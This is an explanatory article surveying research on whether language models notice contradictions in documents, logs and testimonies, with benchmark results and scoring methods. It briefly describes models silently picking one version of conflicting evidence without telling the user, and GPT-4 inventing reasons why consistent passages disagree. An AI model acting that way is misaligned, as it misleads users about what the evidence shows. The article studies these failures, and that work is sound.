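# Detecting contradictions and inconsistencies within evidence supplied to language models

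## What is a contradiction in evidence, and how is noticing it measured?

A contradiction in evidence is a set of statements that cannot all be true together. People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize case files, server logs, company filings and search results, or to make decisions based on them. When parts of that material contradict each other, a model can point this out, or it can pick one version without mentioning the conflict. In the second case, a user who sees only the answer has no easy way to tell that there was a conflict. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how often models notice contradictions, whether they mention them unasked, whether their confidence drops, and what they do next.

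### What counts as a contradiction

Suppose an investigator has three records about one employee's morning. They include a badge entry, which records when the employee's card opened the office door, and a ticket, which is a request in the help desk's queue.

- R1: The login came after the badge entry.
- R2: The ticket closed before the badge entry.
- R3: The ticket closed after the login.

Any two of these can be true together. R1 and R2 fit the order ticket, badge, login. R1 and R3 fit badge, login, ticket. R2 and R3 fit login, ticket, badge. The three cannot all be true, because R1 and R2 together put the ticket before the login and R3 puts it after.

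Logicians call sentences jointly possible if they can all be true at once, and jointly impossible if they can't. A textbook chapter, the Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions*, illustrates this with four sentences about a wild animal park: it has at least four giraffes, it has exactly seven gorillas, it has no more than two Martians, and every giraffe there is a Martian. The four are jointly impossible, but the gorilla sentence plays no part in the conflict. A contradiction is minimal if removing any one sentence makes the rest consistent. R1 to R3 form a minimal contradiction, and so do the animal park sentences without the one about gorillas. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) call such sets minimal unsatisfiable subsets and value them because they show which claims conflict. At least one of R1, R2 and R3 must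 be false, but logic alone can't determine which.

Comparing records two at a time, the obvious way to search a file, finds nothing in this one. He and colleagues prove that larger sets of claims can also be inconsistent as a whole even when every pair is compatible. One of their constructions is equivalent to a ring of light switches, with one claim for each neighbouring pair, either that the two switches are in the same position or that they are in opposite positions. The claims are consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing any one claim therefore changes whether the whole set is consistent, so a reader who skips one can do no better than guess. Checking every combination is infeasible too, because fifty records make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and about a quadrillion subsets in all.

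A model asked to rate pairs of claims can also give compatible claims a lower consistency rating. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT rated pairs drawn from three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT gave lower ratings to the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the earth is flat". These ratings are useful because the two claims together imply that the earth has a red sky, but the two claims are logically compatible.

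The strict definition, that no possible world makes both statements true, is a little too narrow for ordinary text. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) loosens it to include statements that are extremely unlikely to be true together. Its example is "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Each could have sold the other a boat, but most readers would want the conflict pointed out. The paper also requires contradictory texts to concern the same event. Descriptions of a moon as 25 miles across and 5,100 kilometres across don't conflict if one is about a moon of Pluto and the other is about Titan. The same condition applies to the office records. If the employee badged in twice, and R1 refers to the morning entry while R2 refers to the one after lunch, the records don't contradict each other. A test file has to rule out such readings,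 because otherwise a model that doesn't mention a contradiction may have found a consistent reading.

### Conflict with what, and how deep

The clash between R1, R2 and R3 is entirely within the material supplied to the model, which makes it an evidence conflict. Many papers call this inter-context conflict. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) follows an earlier survey in separating it from context–memory conflict, where a document contradicts what the model learned in training, and from intra-memory conflict, where things the model learned in training contradict each other. In a standard example of context–memory conflict, from *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a document names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services, but the model learned in training that the head is Andy Jassy.

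The distinction matters because conflict between documents and memory can affect a model's answers strongly enough to hide other effects. Sun and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore an accompanying passage. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's belief and 33.7% when it plausibly contradicted that belief. If a test of evidence conflict uses famous facts, a model may simply choose whichever document matches its memory, and the score will be poor evidence of whether it compared the documents. *ReCon* (2026) deals with this by first asking the model each question without documents. The answers differ between models, so the same documents can contradict one model's memory and agree with another's. Invented records, such as this employee's ticket, avoid most of the problem because no model learned about them in training.

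Evidence conflicts also differ in how hard they are to notice. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a conflict explicit if at most one step of inference reveals it, and implicit if it takes two or more steps across several items. The conflict between "the login came after the badge entry" and "the login came before the badge entry" is explicit. The conflict among the three office records is implicit because a reader has to combine R1 and R2 and then compare the result with R3.

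Their dataset of 5,781 items also shows how loosely the field uses the word "conflict". It includes pairs of correct diagnoses in which one is more specific than the other, documents about different people who share a name, and statements that were true at different dates. None of these is a contradiction in the sense used here, so a model that reports no contradiction in them is correct. A single score for "handling conflict" can therefore mix two quite different abilities.

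### Honest records disagree too

Contradictions in evidence often arise without anyone lying. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and crafted misinformation as sources of conflict inside a prompt. Liu and Roth cite a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictory pairs from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, and mismatched numbers were the largest class, at 29%. They attribute real contradictions mainly to reports changing as facts come in, as when a death toll rises, and to different parties seeing an event differently.

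Contradictions in computer logs usually come from inaccurate clocks. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its 2006 guide to log management that timestamps might put event A 45 seconds before event B when A happened two minutes after B. Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled more than 8,000 web servers for over six months and found that only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of the correct time. That figure is probably too low for servers today because automatic synchronisation has spread since. But Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) list system errors, changes by the user and gaps between server and device as reasons to distrust the time on a phone.

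Timestamps from accurate clocks can still be misread, because many logs leave out the time zone. Simon, in *When Time Lies*, gives the example of a web server on the US Pacific coast that logs an alert at 01:59:50, a British firewall that logs a related event at 09:59:50, and a monitoring system in India that logs a match at 15:29:50. In winter, all three events happened at the same instant. In summer, when the US and Britain are both on daylight saving time, the first two happened together, an hour before the third.

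A wrong clock produces a contradiction only when there is a second source for the same order of events. On its own, it gives a wrong but consistent timeline, because any three timestamps fall into some order. Suppose the employee badges in at 9:00, logs in at 9:05 and closes the ticket at 9:20, but the door's clock runs an hour fast and stamps the entry 10:00. A guard who watched the arrival writes R1, and a server that handles both logins and tickets supplies R3. An analyst who checks the ticket against the door log then writes R2 in good faith. A clerk who typed 19:00 instead of 9:00 would have caused the same contradiction.

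Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Was the clock correct?* that tampering can skew a clock just as a failing battery can, so the contradiction alone does not settle whether somebody forged a record, but it is a reason to look further. The order of events can be decisive in a criminal case. Vanini and colleagues imagine a suspect who searched the web for the effects of potassium cyanide. The search is incriminating if it happened before the victim's death, but may be mere curiosity if it happened after the news broke.

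### Four ways to measure noticing

Give a model the office file, and "did it notice?" can mean at least four things.

The simplest measure is prompted detection, in which the researcher tells the model to look for contradictions and counts how many it finds. To measure spontaneous flagging, the researcher gives the model another task, such as writing a timeline of the morning, and checks whether it mentions the contradiction without being asked. Silent resolution is when the model picks one order of events, or blends the records into one account, without telling the user.

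Change in confidence is how much the model's certainty about its answer shifts when the evidence conflicts. If a model is 95% sure of when the ticket closed given a consistent file, it should be less sure given R1 to R3. Researchers can measure confidence by the certainty the model expresses in words or percentages, or by the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, and the two measures may disagree.

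Change in action applies to agents, which are models that work in steps and call tools such as searches or log queries. An agent that has noticed the contradiction might check the door controller's settings or hold off on a conclusion, while one that hasn't will close the case.

These measurements can give different results for the same system. A model may find a contradiction whenever someone asks about it, yet write a timeline that leaves it out when nobody does. An agent may run an extra query without telling the user why. It can also be hard to separate prompted from spontaneous noticing. Sun and colleagues include a task modelled on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents and the model answers from them. The model gets two passages that disagree, isn't told which to trust, and receives credit for recognising both answers. But it chooses from a list of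 options that includes both answers, which is itself a hint.

### Scoring the reports

Recall is the share of real contradictions that the model reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and the rest are false alarms. One test set, which NIST annotated using guidelines from de Marneffe and colleagues, contains 72 contradictions in 800 pairs of texts and shows why one measure is not enough. The models in this table are imaginary.

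| Model | Real contradictions reported (of 72) | False alarms (of 728) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 72 | 728 | 100% | 9% |
| Flags half the pairs at random | 36 | 364 | 50% | 9% |
| Flags with some care | 36 | 12 | 50% | 75% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

A useless model can score well on accuracy or recall alone, since flagging no pairs labels 91% of them correctly and flagging every pair gives perfect recall. De Marneffe and colleagues' 2008 system reached 61.9% precision and 31.7% recall on a similar set. Removing its check that both texts concerned the same event lowered precision to 55.1% and raised recall by about one point.

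Precision also depends on what share of the pairs the researcher made contradictory. The model that flags everything would have 50% precision if half the pairs were contradictory, and would score 100% on both measures if all of them were.

### Why a test needs matched versions

Some tests come close to that last case. Chadalapaka, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Shot Learning for Fictional Claim Verification*, negated one random sentence in each of 2,000 stories and trained a system to identify it. Because the test included no unaltered stories, the score measures how well the system locates an error rather than whether it notices that there is one.

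The way they planted the errors is also a problem. By their own definition, a sentence is a continuity error only if the other sentences imply its opposite, and randomly negating a sentence often won't meet that condition. Changing "it was raining" to "it was not raining" creates no contradiction unless another sentence implies that it rained, for example by describing someone getting wet. Their human readers scored only 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They read only ten stories, but the lack of real contradictions in some of them may be part of the reason.

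A better test gives the model two versions of the same file, in separate sessions, with one small difference between them. In the office file, if R3 is changed from "after the login" to "before the login", all three records fit the order ticket, badge, login. Only a model that flags the original and does not flag the altered version has shown that it noticed the contradiction. The score can be the share of contradictory files flagged minus the share of consistent files flagged, so a model that flags every file scores zero.

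Unrelated consistent files would make a weaker comparison, since they differ in length, subject and style, and a model might react to any of these. Varying which record changes also helps. Reversing any one of R1, R2 and R3 makes the file consistent, while reversing all three produces a new contradiction. Two of the eight possible versions are therefore contradictory, and a model can't tell which from the wording of any single record.

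For part of their study, Yang and colleagues build matched pairs that keep the question and its surroundings the same and alter only the evidence, mostly by removing the conflicting items. This is better than having no consistent version, but removal tends to make the consistent file shorter, so length alone could help tell the two apart, a problem that swapping a word avoids.

Matching each contradictory file with a consistent version matters even more when measuring confidence and action, because there is no right answer to count. A model's 70% confidence on the contradictory file may be the confidence it reports on everything, and an agent that checks the door log twice may always do so. Only a comparison with the consistent version can show whether the contradiction made any difference.

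## How many contradictions do models find in a long document when told to look?

When told to look, a good model now finds most of the errors that experts insert into a long document. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 76% of them in a test that used financial filings, government reports and books. It did best on short labour-market reports (92%) and worst on municipal bond disclosures (60%), which average about 200 pages. Scores on naturally occurring errors are lower, though they come from older models and much smaller samples.

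*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) presents the test, FIND (Finding INconsistencies in Documents). Most of the researchers work at Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global. The GPT-5.5 score comes from Kensho's later summary, *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). An earlier dataset, ContraDoc (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023–24), collected self-contradictory news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages, while FIND mostly uses documents that companies and governments pay people to check. Experts told the researchers that verifying just the tables in a comparable financial report takes four hours on average.

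### How FIND works

FIND contains 500 documents, 375 for testing models and 125 for development. They come in equal numbers from five sources: US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports, S&P's analyses of upcoming bond deals, quarterly filings by public companies, disclosures by towns and school districts that borrow money, and non-fiction books from Project Gutenberg. The median length is about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or 60 pages, and a quarter of the documents are longer than 78,000 tokens. Financial experts inserted one error into each document. Creating, annotating and reviewing an error took two hours on average.

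One of the errors is in a school district's enrolment table. Two of its columns read:

| School level | 2019–20 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-kindergarten | 180 | 176 |
| Elementary | 1,507 | 1,431 |
| Middle | 1,174 | 1,103 |
| Junior high | 838 | 820 |
| High school | 1,509 | 1,517 |
| Total | 5,155 | 5,047 |

The 2020–21 figures add up, but the 2019–20 figures sum to 5,208, 53 more than the total in the table. Like the badge, login and ticket records, these six numbers form a minimal contradiction, and nothing in the column shows which one the expert changed. To find the error, a model has to do the addition even though nothing in the wording prompts it to.

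Of the 375 errors in the test documents, 204 are numeric like this one. Another 63 are conceptual. For example, one company filing classifies revenue as a short-term liability even though the company expects to recognise it more than a year later. This conflicts with accounting practice rather than with another sentence in the filing. The remaining 108 are structural, such as a passage about part-time workers that refers the reader to a table about occupations. An auditor would want to know about all of these errors, but some are not strictly contradictions. GPT-5 found 68% of the numeric errors, 70% of the conceptual ones and 54% of the structural ones, so leaving out the looser categories would not change its overall detection rate much.

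The researchers ask the model to list every inconsistency in the document, quote the conflicting passages word for word, and explain each conflict. They ask for a list because a model limited to one answer might report a genuine mistake in the original document instead of the inserted error. They then measure how closely the quotations match the passages that the experts marked, and how closely the explanation matches the experts' own. For the main score, another model, GPT-4.1, judges whether anything on the list is the inserted error. On 200 responses, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of human graders (0.96 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

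GPT-5 scores much lower on quotations, at 33%, than the 64% it gets from the judge. The lower score seems to reflect a harsh scoring rule more than a failure to find the error. The rule penalises small differences in wording, and GPT-5's quotations averaged 26 tokens, while the experts' averaged 11.

A model gets no credit for flagging documents indiscriminately, because it has to identify the specific error. A long enough list of guesses could include the error by chance, but GPT-5 listed only about three items per document.

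### Length and position

The table gives the percentage of inserted errors found.

| Source | Average length (tokens) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour reports | 10,000 | 88 | 87 | 92 |
| Bond deal analyses | 12,000 | 71 | 67 | 83 |
| Quarterly filings | 63,000 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Books | 109,000 | 45 | 52 | 63 |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 40 | 43 | 60 |
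| All | 63,000 | 61 | 64 | 76 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B did worse than GPT-5, finding 39% and 23% of the contradictions respectively. OpenAI's models have improved quickly, though. The small GPT-5.4 mini scored 67%, slightly more than the full-sized GPT-5.

Models mostly score lower on longer documents, but length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 did better on quarterly filings than on bond deal analyses a fifth as long. Lovering and colleagues adjusted for source and type of error and found that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.6 points for every extra 10,000 tokens. This is still a correlation, since the documents differ and contain different errors. The researchers cut documents off at around 105,000 tokens, but only the Gemma models lost any relevant passages, and only in two documents, so missing text doesn't explain the drop.

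*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of length because it keeps the errors fixed and varies the amount of surrounding material. It uses 384 mismatches that peer reviewers noticed in papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. In one case, a figure and the text define the same quantity differently. The model sees only the conflicting excerpts, the full page or pages containing them, or the whole paper, and picks the correct description of the mismatch from four options.

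GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting chose correctly 63.8% of the time with excerpts alone, 58.1% with full pages and 46.9% with the whole paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 54.7% and then 39.8%. The whole paper was also given in a different format, as five collages of page images, so small print may account for some of the drop.

Random guessing would score 25%, but the wording of the options can also reveal the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right description 61.2% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Selch and colleagues therefore rewrote the options in a uniform structured format, which cut this to 37.8%. They used that format for the main results, so Gemini's last figure, for the entire paper, is only two points higher than its score with none of it. The question also states that there is an inconsistency, so even a high score would not show that a model can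 find one unaided.

It is harder to tell whether an error's position matters. In FIND, 78 of the 375 inserted errors were missed by every model in the original study. The documents containing them had a median length of about 76,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the rest. The missed errors also tended to come later, at a median of 27% of the way through the document, compared with 16% for the others. But the experts put most errors in the first half of their documents, so FIND contains few late errors. About three-quarters of GPT-5's reports also concerned the first half. It may read beginnings more carefully, or it may have found more errors there because the experts put more there. Its reports were correct about as often for later passages as for earlier ones.

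### Why people have to judge precision

GPT-5 listed about three items per document and found the inserted error in 64% of documents. Its precision would be about 20% if only the inserted errors counted as correct, but many of the other items were real errors in the original documents.

The annotators checked these other reports for a sample of 25 documents from each source and judged 52.5% of the reports to be genuine inconsistencies, ranging from 42% in quarterly filings to 66% in bond disclosures. Two of the researchers did the same for 50 computational linguistics papers and accepted 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions, or 69%. The papers' own authors had missed these errors. One paper reported a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 score of 63.66. These figures are inconsistent, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and can't be higher than both.

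Most of the errors were minor, and none in the research papers affected their conclusions. Some of the papers were not final versions.

Graders could label a report a real inconsistency, not an inconsistency, or uncertain. The financial experts initially agreed on only 59% of the reports and settled the rest by discussion. They also found some reports useful even though they didn't identify strict inconsistencies, such as those pointing out a confusing passage. Including these raises the 52.5% figure to 66.6%.

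The enrolment table shows how such borderline cases arise. The sentence above it introduces figures for the last five school years, but the table printed in the FIND paper covers only four. Perhaps the researchers removed a column to save space. A model that reported the mismatch would be right about the text it was given, but the full bond disclosure may be consistent.

Lovering and colleagues ran into the same problem when they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check drafts of their own paper. Gemini flagged the figure of 136 out of 196 because a table elsewhere implied that about 148 of about 208 suggestions were real. Both sets of numbers were correct. The first left out 12 errors that the researchers already knew about, but the abstract did not say so. A reader would have to know how the researchers had counted to tell whether Gemini had found a contradiction.

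GPT-5 and Gemini found five new, genuine inconsistencies in the drafts, including a compute time of 2.1 minutes per document that did not fit a total of six hours for 420 documents. Gemini also found an error the researchers had inserted deliberately, but GPT-5 missed it.

At least one more contradiction remained in the first public version, which Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) posted that December. It cites a study by Kurfali and Östling as evidence that models detect conflicts poorly, but in the next paragraph says the same study found that models "frequently detect the conflict". The 2026 version changes this to "frequently do not detect". The researchers do not include this contradiction among the errors they credit either model with finding, although the two statements were only a few lines apart.

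People also miss many contradictions. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several models on financial documents, mostly Chinese, that contained inserted errors. In the category that includes conflicting statements and incompatible dates, GPT-4o found 57% of the errors and people found 44%. But GPT-4o raised far more false alarms, with only 28% of its reports correct, against 85% of the people's. The scoring gives no credit for reporting real errors in the original documents, which probably makes both the 28% and the 85% too low. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

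### Errors inserted in scientific papers

Scores for scientific papers vary widely, partly because researchers choose how hard to make the errors. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 insert errors in papers accepted at ICML, another machine learning conference. Each model listed a paper's main claims, then altered one or more passages to undermine one of them. The final set has 713 altered papers with one error each, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5. They come from a pool of 623 originals, so some papers appear twice with different errors. GPT-5 was best at finding the errors, but its ten highest-ranked suggestions included the error only 39.1% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 21.5% with ten suggestions.

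These numbers are low by design. Xi and colleagues first discarded errors that the model that inserted them rated as too easy. They then asked a fresh copy of that model to find each remaining error, and discarded the ones it found. GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 remaining errors it had inserted, or 53%.

GPT-5 later found 31% of the errors it had inserted, although it had missed all of them during filtering. The final test's more lenient scoring may explain some of this, and the format also changed from source code to PDF. But the result also suggests that missing an error on one reading doesn't mean the model can't find it.

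FLAWS also covers more than contradictions. Under the instructions, the flaws had to be conceptual and stay coherent with the surrounding text, and the researchers who checked a sample saw no surface inconsistencies. A paper can draw a conclusion that its experiment doesn't support without contradicting itself. A model can therefore score low on FLAWS and high on FIND.

Newer models do better on a different set of paper errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on papers from eight fields with inserted errors, including altered formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments. Given a single prompt to review the whole paper, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%. Both ran without their reasoning mode, so these may not be their best scores.

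The same models found more when they worked through a paper one passage at a time. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a University of Chicago lab that checks each passage against its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. With this system, GPT-5.5 rose to 71.6% and Opus 4.7 to 68.1%. Much of the difficulty with long documents therefore seems to come from how a model goes through them.

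Different models also miss different errors. Six models using OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors. In the original FIND study, the models together found 79%, while GPT-5 alone found 64%. These totals don't measure precision, and pooling the models' reports also pools their false alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, most complaints about its comments concerned false positives and trivial points.

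Other researchers have deleted the passages a model has already flagged and asked again, as in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026). Others have searched a whole collection for conflicts, as the system CLAIRE does with Wikipedia.

### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

Nobody has a complete list of the natural errors in a long document, so researchers can measure recall only on errors that somebody has already found. Lovering and colleagues measured it this way twice, and both results were worse than FIND's headline figure.

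They first collected 45 financial reports containing errors that analysts had come across in published documents. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, finding 11% of the errors, and GPT-5 found 7%. Most of these errors involve sums over long tables. Spotting one takes an average of 19 separate pieces of text, compared with five for an inserted error. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of long additions more than the difficulty of finding natural errors in general.

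The second set is closer to a fair comparison. It contains 25 computational linguistics papers whose authors corrected an inconsistency in a later version. Given the uncorrected versions, GPT-5 found the known error in 12 of the 25, or 48%. With so few papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the result doesn't clearly differ from the 64% for inserted errors.

In carefully checked documents, natural errors are probably harder to find than inserted ones. Natural errors got past the documents' writers and editors, who probably caught the easiest ones, while inserted errors are added after those checks. This argument is weaker for research papers, which seem to get less checking. GPT-5 found about three previously unnoticed inconsistencies per paper, compared with about one per financial document.

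The mix of errors has the opposite effect. He, Gu and colleagues found 187 errors in 50 real financial documents. Only 18% were reasoning errors, the category that includes contradictions, and more than half were simpler slips such as impossible dates or missing numbers. They deliberately raised the share of reasoning errors to 27% in their benchmark. An average over inserted errors can therefore be lower than an average over real ones, even if each inserted contradiction is no harder than a real one.

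So FIND's 76% is a reasonable guide to how often GPT-5.5 finds a new mistake in a finished document, such as a figure mistyped during a late edit, but it doesn't reliably show how many old mistakes remain after GPT-5.5 checks an audited report.

Errors written by models may be less like natural ones. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) use passages of about 87 words that language models wrote, altered and checked without human review. They tell the model that each passage contains a conflict and ask which of 11 types it is, such as numerical, temporal or logical. GPT-5.4 named the right type 61.3% of the time. This score measures classification rather than detection, because the model never has to decide whether a passage contains a conflict. It also isn't directly comparable with FIND's scores by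 type, which use three much broader categories.

An example from the paper shows what can go wrong without human review. A company policy requires certification for all frontline staff, then mentions hazard training and says that participation is voluntary for non-supervisory personnel. The dataset labels the two rules as incompatible, but if "participation" refers to the training, a worker could skip the training and still need the certificate.

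## Which contradictions between documents and testimonies are hardest to find?

Models most often miss contradictions that take several steps of inference to see, and those between statements that are worded differently. Whether the statements are in the same document matters less. A 2025 test suggested that models compare two documents well and check a single document badly, but a November 2026 study found the opposite. The wording of the contradictions probably explains much of the difference between these results.

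### Within one document or between several

In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) tested whether models could check a set of documents for contradictions before using it to answer a question. Some sets had a contradiction within one document, some had one between two documents, and others had what they call a conditional contradiction, in which a third document makes two compatible documents conflict. In their example, one document says the Smiths always vacation somewhere tropical in winter, and another says they enjoy skiing every winter. Both can be true until a third adds that they take only one vacation a year, always in winter.

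The researchers started with documents from HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and used Claude 3 Sonnet to write the contradictions. For the first two kinds, Claude reversed the meaning of a sentence and wrote a paragraph that continued from the reversed version. The researchers added this text either to the same document or to the set as a separate document. For conditional contradictions, Claude wrote all three documents. Of the 1,867 sets, 700 contained no contradiction. The models had to say whether the documents contained conflicting information by answering yes or no.

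The table gives the percentage of contradictions that three of the four models reported. The conditional figures follow from each model's overall recall and the number of sets of each kind.

| Model and prompt | Between two documents | Conditional | Within one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 89 | 45 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 49 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, plain | 57 | 13 | 21 |
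| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 83 | 44 | 45 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, plain | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 64 | 23 | 20 |

All three models did best on contradictions between two documents. Gokul and colleagues rank contradictions within one document as the hardest, which is clearly true for Llama. But with the plain prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet did worse on conditional contradictions than on those within one document. False alarms were rare. Llama with the plain prompt flagged about 8% of the consistent sets, and Sonnet with the step-by-step prompt flagged about 5%.

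Adding only an instruction to think step by step before answering raised Sonnet's overall recall from 30% to 57% but cut Llama's from 54% to 20%. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

Most of the models did about as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart in the set. Sonnet gained 18.8 points with the plain prompt, but only 0.7 with the step-by-step one. People, by contrast, miss more contradictions when the two halves are far apart, according to psychological research cited in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. But a HotpotQA question normally comes with about ten short paragraphs, so "far apart" here is still close compared with the distances in a 60-page filing.

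The conditional scores are probably too low. Two annotators looked at 40 of the conditional sets and found a conflict in only 17, compared with 84 of 100 for the other two kinds. Gokul and colleagues think this shows how subtle the contradictions are, but it seems at least as likely that many of the sets contain no contradiction.

In one of the paper's examples, the first two documents are word-for-word identical, so no third document could make them contradict each other. The example about the Smiths isn't necessarily a contradiction either, because they could ski near home without counting it as a vacation. A model that correctly answers "no" to such a set is marked wrong.

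### Why the order reversed

In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted 100 contradictions into the personnel policies of an unnamed local government. They count two rules as contradictory if both cover some situation in which nobody could obey both. GPT-5.1, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found 82–94% of the contradictions within one policy, but only 55–59% of those between two policies. The gap was smaller in a university's regulations, where the models found 85–89% and 74–83% respectively.

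The contradictions in the two studies are worded differently. In one of the 2025 examples, a document describes Apple Remote Desktop as a Macintosh application, and another says in almost the same words that it is not one. Sami and colleagues rewrote each cross-document contradiction in the vocabulary of the policy they inserted it into, so that the two clauses would not share wording. This makes the conflict harder to spot and to search for. Their system first retrieves pairs of clauses that might conflict and then has a model judge each pair. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the system missed 24 of the 100 contradictions. The first stage failed to retrieve eight of them, and GPT-5.1 rejected the other 16, mostly because it decided that the two clauses governed different situations.

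An older study also suggests that shared wording helps. In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of short texts that supported different answers to a question, such as who won *Britain's Next Top Model* in 2016. GPT-4 detected 80% of the conflicts when the texts were nearly identical apart from the answer, and 69% when they were written independently. Presumably a conflict is easier to spot when there are fewer other differences between the texts.

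The number of conflicting facts mattered even more. In texts that Cheng and colleagues built from four facts each, GPT-4 detected 71% of the conflicts when the texts disagreed on one fact and 98% when they disagreed on two. Like the models in the 2025 study, those in *ECON* seldom raised false alarms but missed many conflicts. On single-sentence texts, Claude 3 Sonnet had 97% precision and 73% recall, and GPT-4 had 92% and 66%.

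The low scores on single documents may also be partly due to how the question was asked. The 2025 models mostly answered no when asked for a yes or no. When Sami and colleagues asked Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick to list every contradiction in whole policies, the models found more than 90% of the inserted ones, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct.

### Real contradictions and false alarms

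*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) uses contradictions found in Wikipedia rather than ones inserted for a test. Wikipedia's editors can tag an article as inconsistent. The researchers checked 261 of these tags, confirmed 130, and used those to write 253 questions, each with two conflicting passages. About a third of the contradictions are implicit. For instance, one passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other says that 1,959 people were aboard and 1,195 died. To compare the two, the reader has to subtract to get 764 survivors.

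For 48 of the questions, the researchers asked five models whether the passages conflicted, then edited the passages by hand to remove the conflict and asked again. GPT-4 recognised about 88% of the contradictions (89.6% according to a table in the paper). But it confirmed only 44% of the edited pairs as free of conflict, and often made up a reason why they disagreed. Llama 3 70B had the same problem, recognising 77% of the contradictions and confirming 48% of the edited pairs. Mixtral 8x7B had the opposite problem. It confirmed 83% of the edited pairs but recognised only 4% of the contradictions, so it hardly distinguished between the two.

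GPT-4's false alarms contrast sharply with its 92% precision in *ECON*. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because asking whether passages contain conflicting information "that could result in different answers" encourages a positive answer. Real passages also differ in many harmless ways that a model can misclassify as conflicts.

Newer models seem to be better at judging both conflicting and conflict-free items. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini correctly judged 90% of the conflicting items and 96% of the conflict-free ones. These items come from other datasets, and the model used a procedure that counts which sources support a claim, so its results are only loosely comparable with GPT-4's.

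Missing context also causes false alarms. A policy often states a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next. Read alone, the rule can seem to contradict a clause elsewhere that the exception permits. When GPT-5.1 judged pairs of clauses from the local government's policies without the surrounding text, it raised 29 false alarms. With five clauses of context on either side, it raised 5, but it also found slightly fewer of the real contradictions, 76 instead of 81.

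### When noticing takes inference

Implicit contradictions are harder to find than explicit ones in nearly every test that separates the two. In *WikiContradict*, GPT-4 recognised 97% of the explicit contradictions and 76% of the implicit ones, and Llama 3 70B recognised 93% and 47%, although fewer than twenty of the 48 items were implicit. *eTracer* (2026) reports F1 scores for GPT-4o of 89.5 on explicit contradictions and 61.5 on implicit ones, compared with 91.3 and 81.5 for the newer Qwen3-235B. The gap is therefore shrinking, mostly because models are getting better at the implicit cases. In the *CLASH* policies, however, recall was still 12 to 22 points lower for subtle contradictions than for obvious ones.

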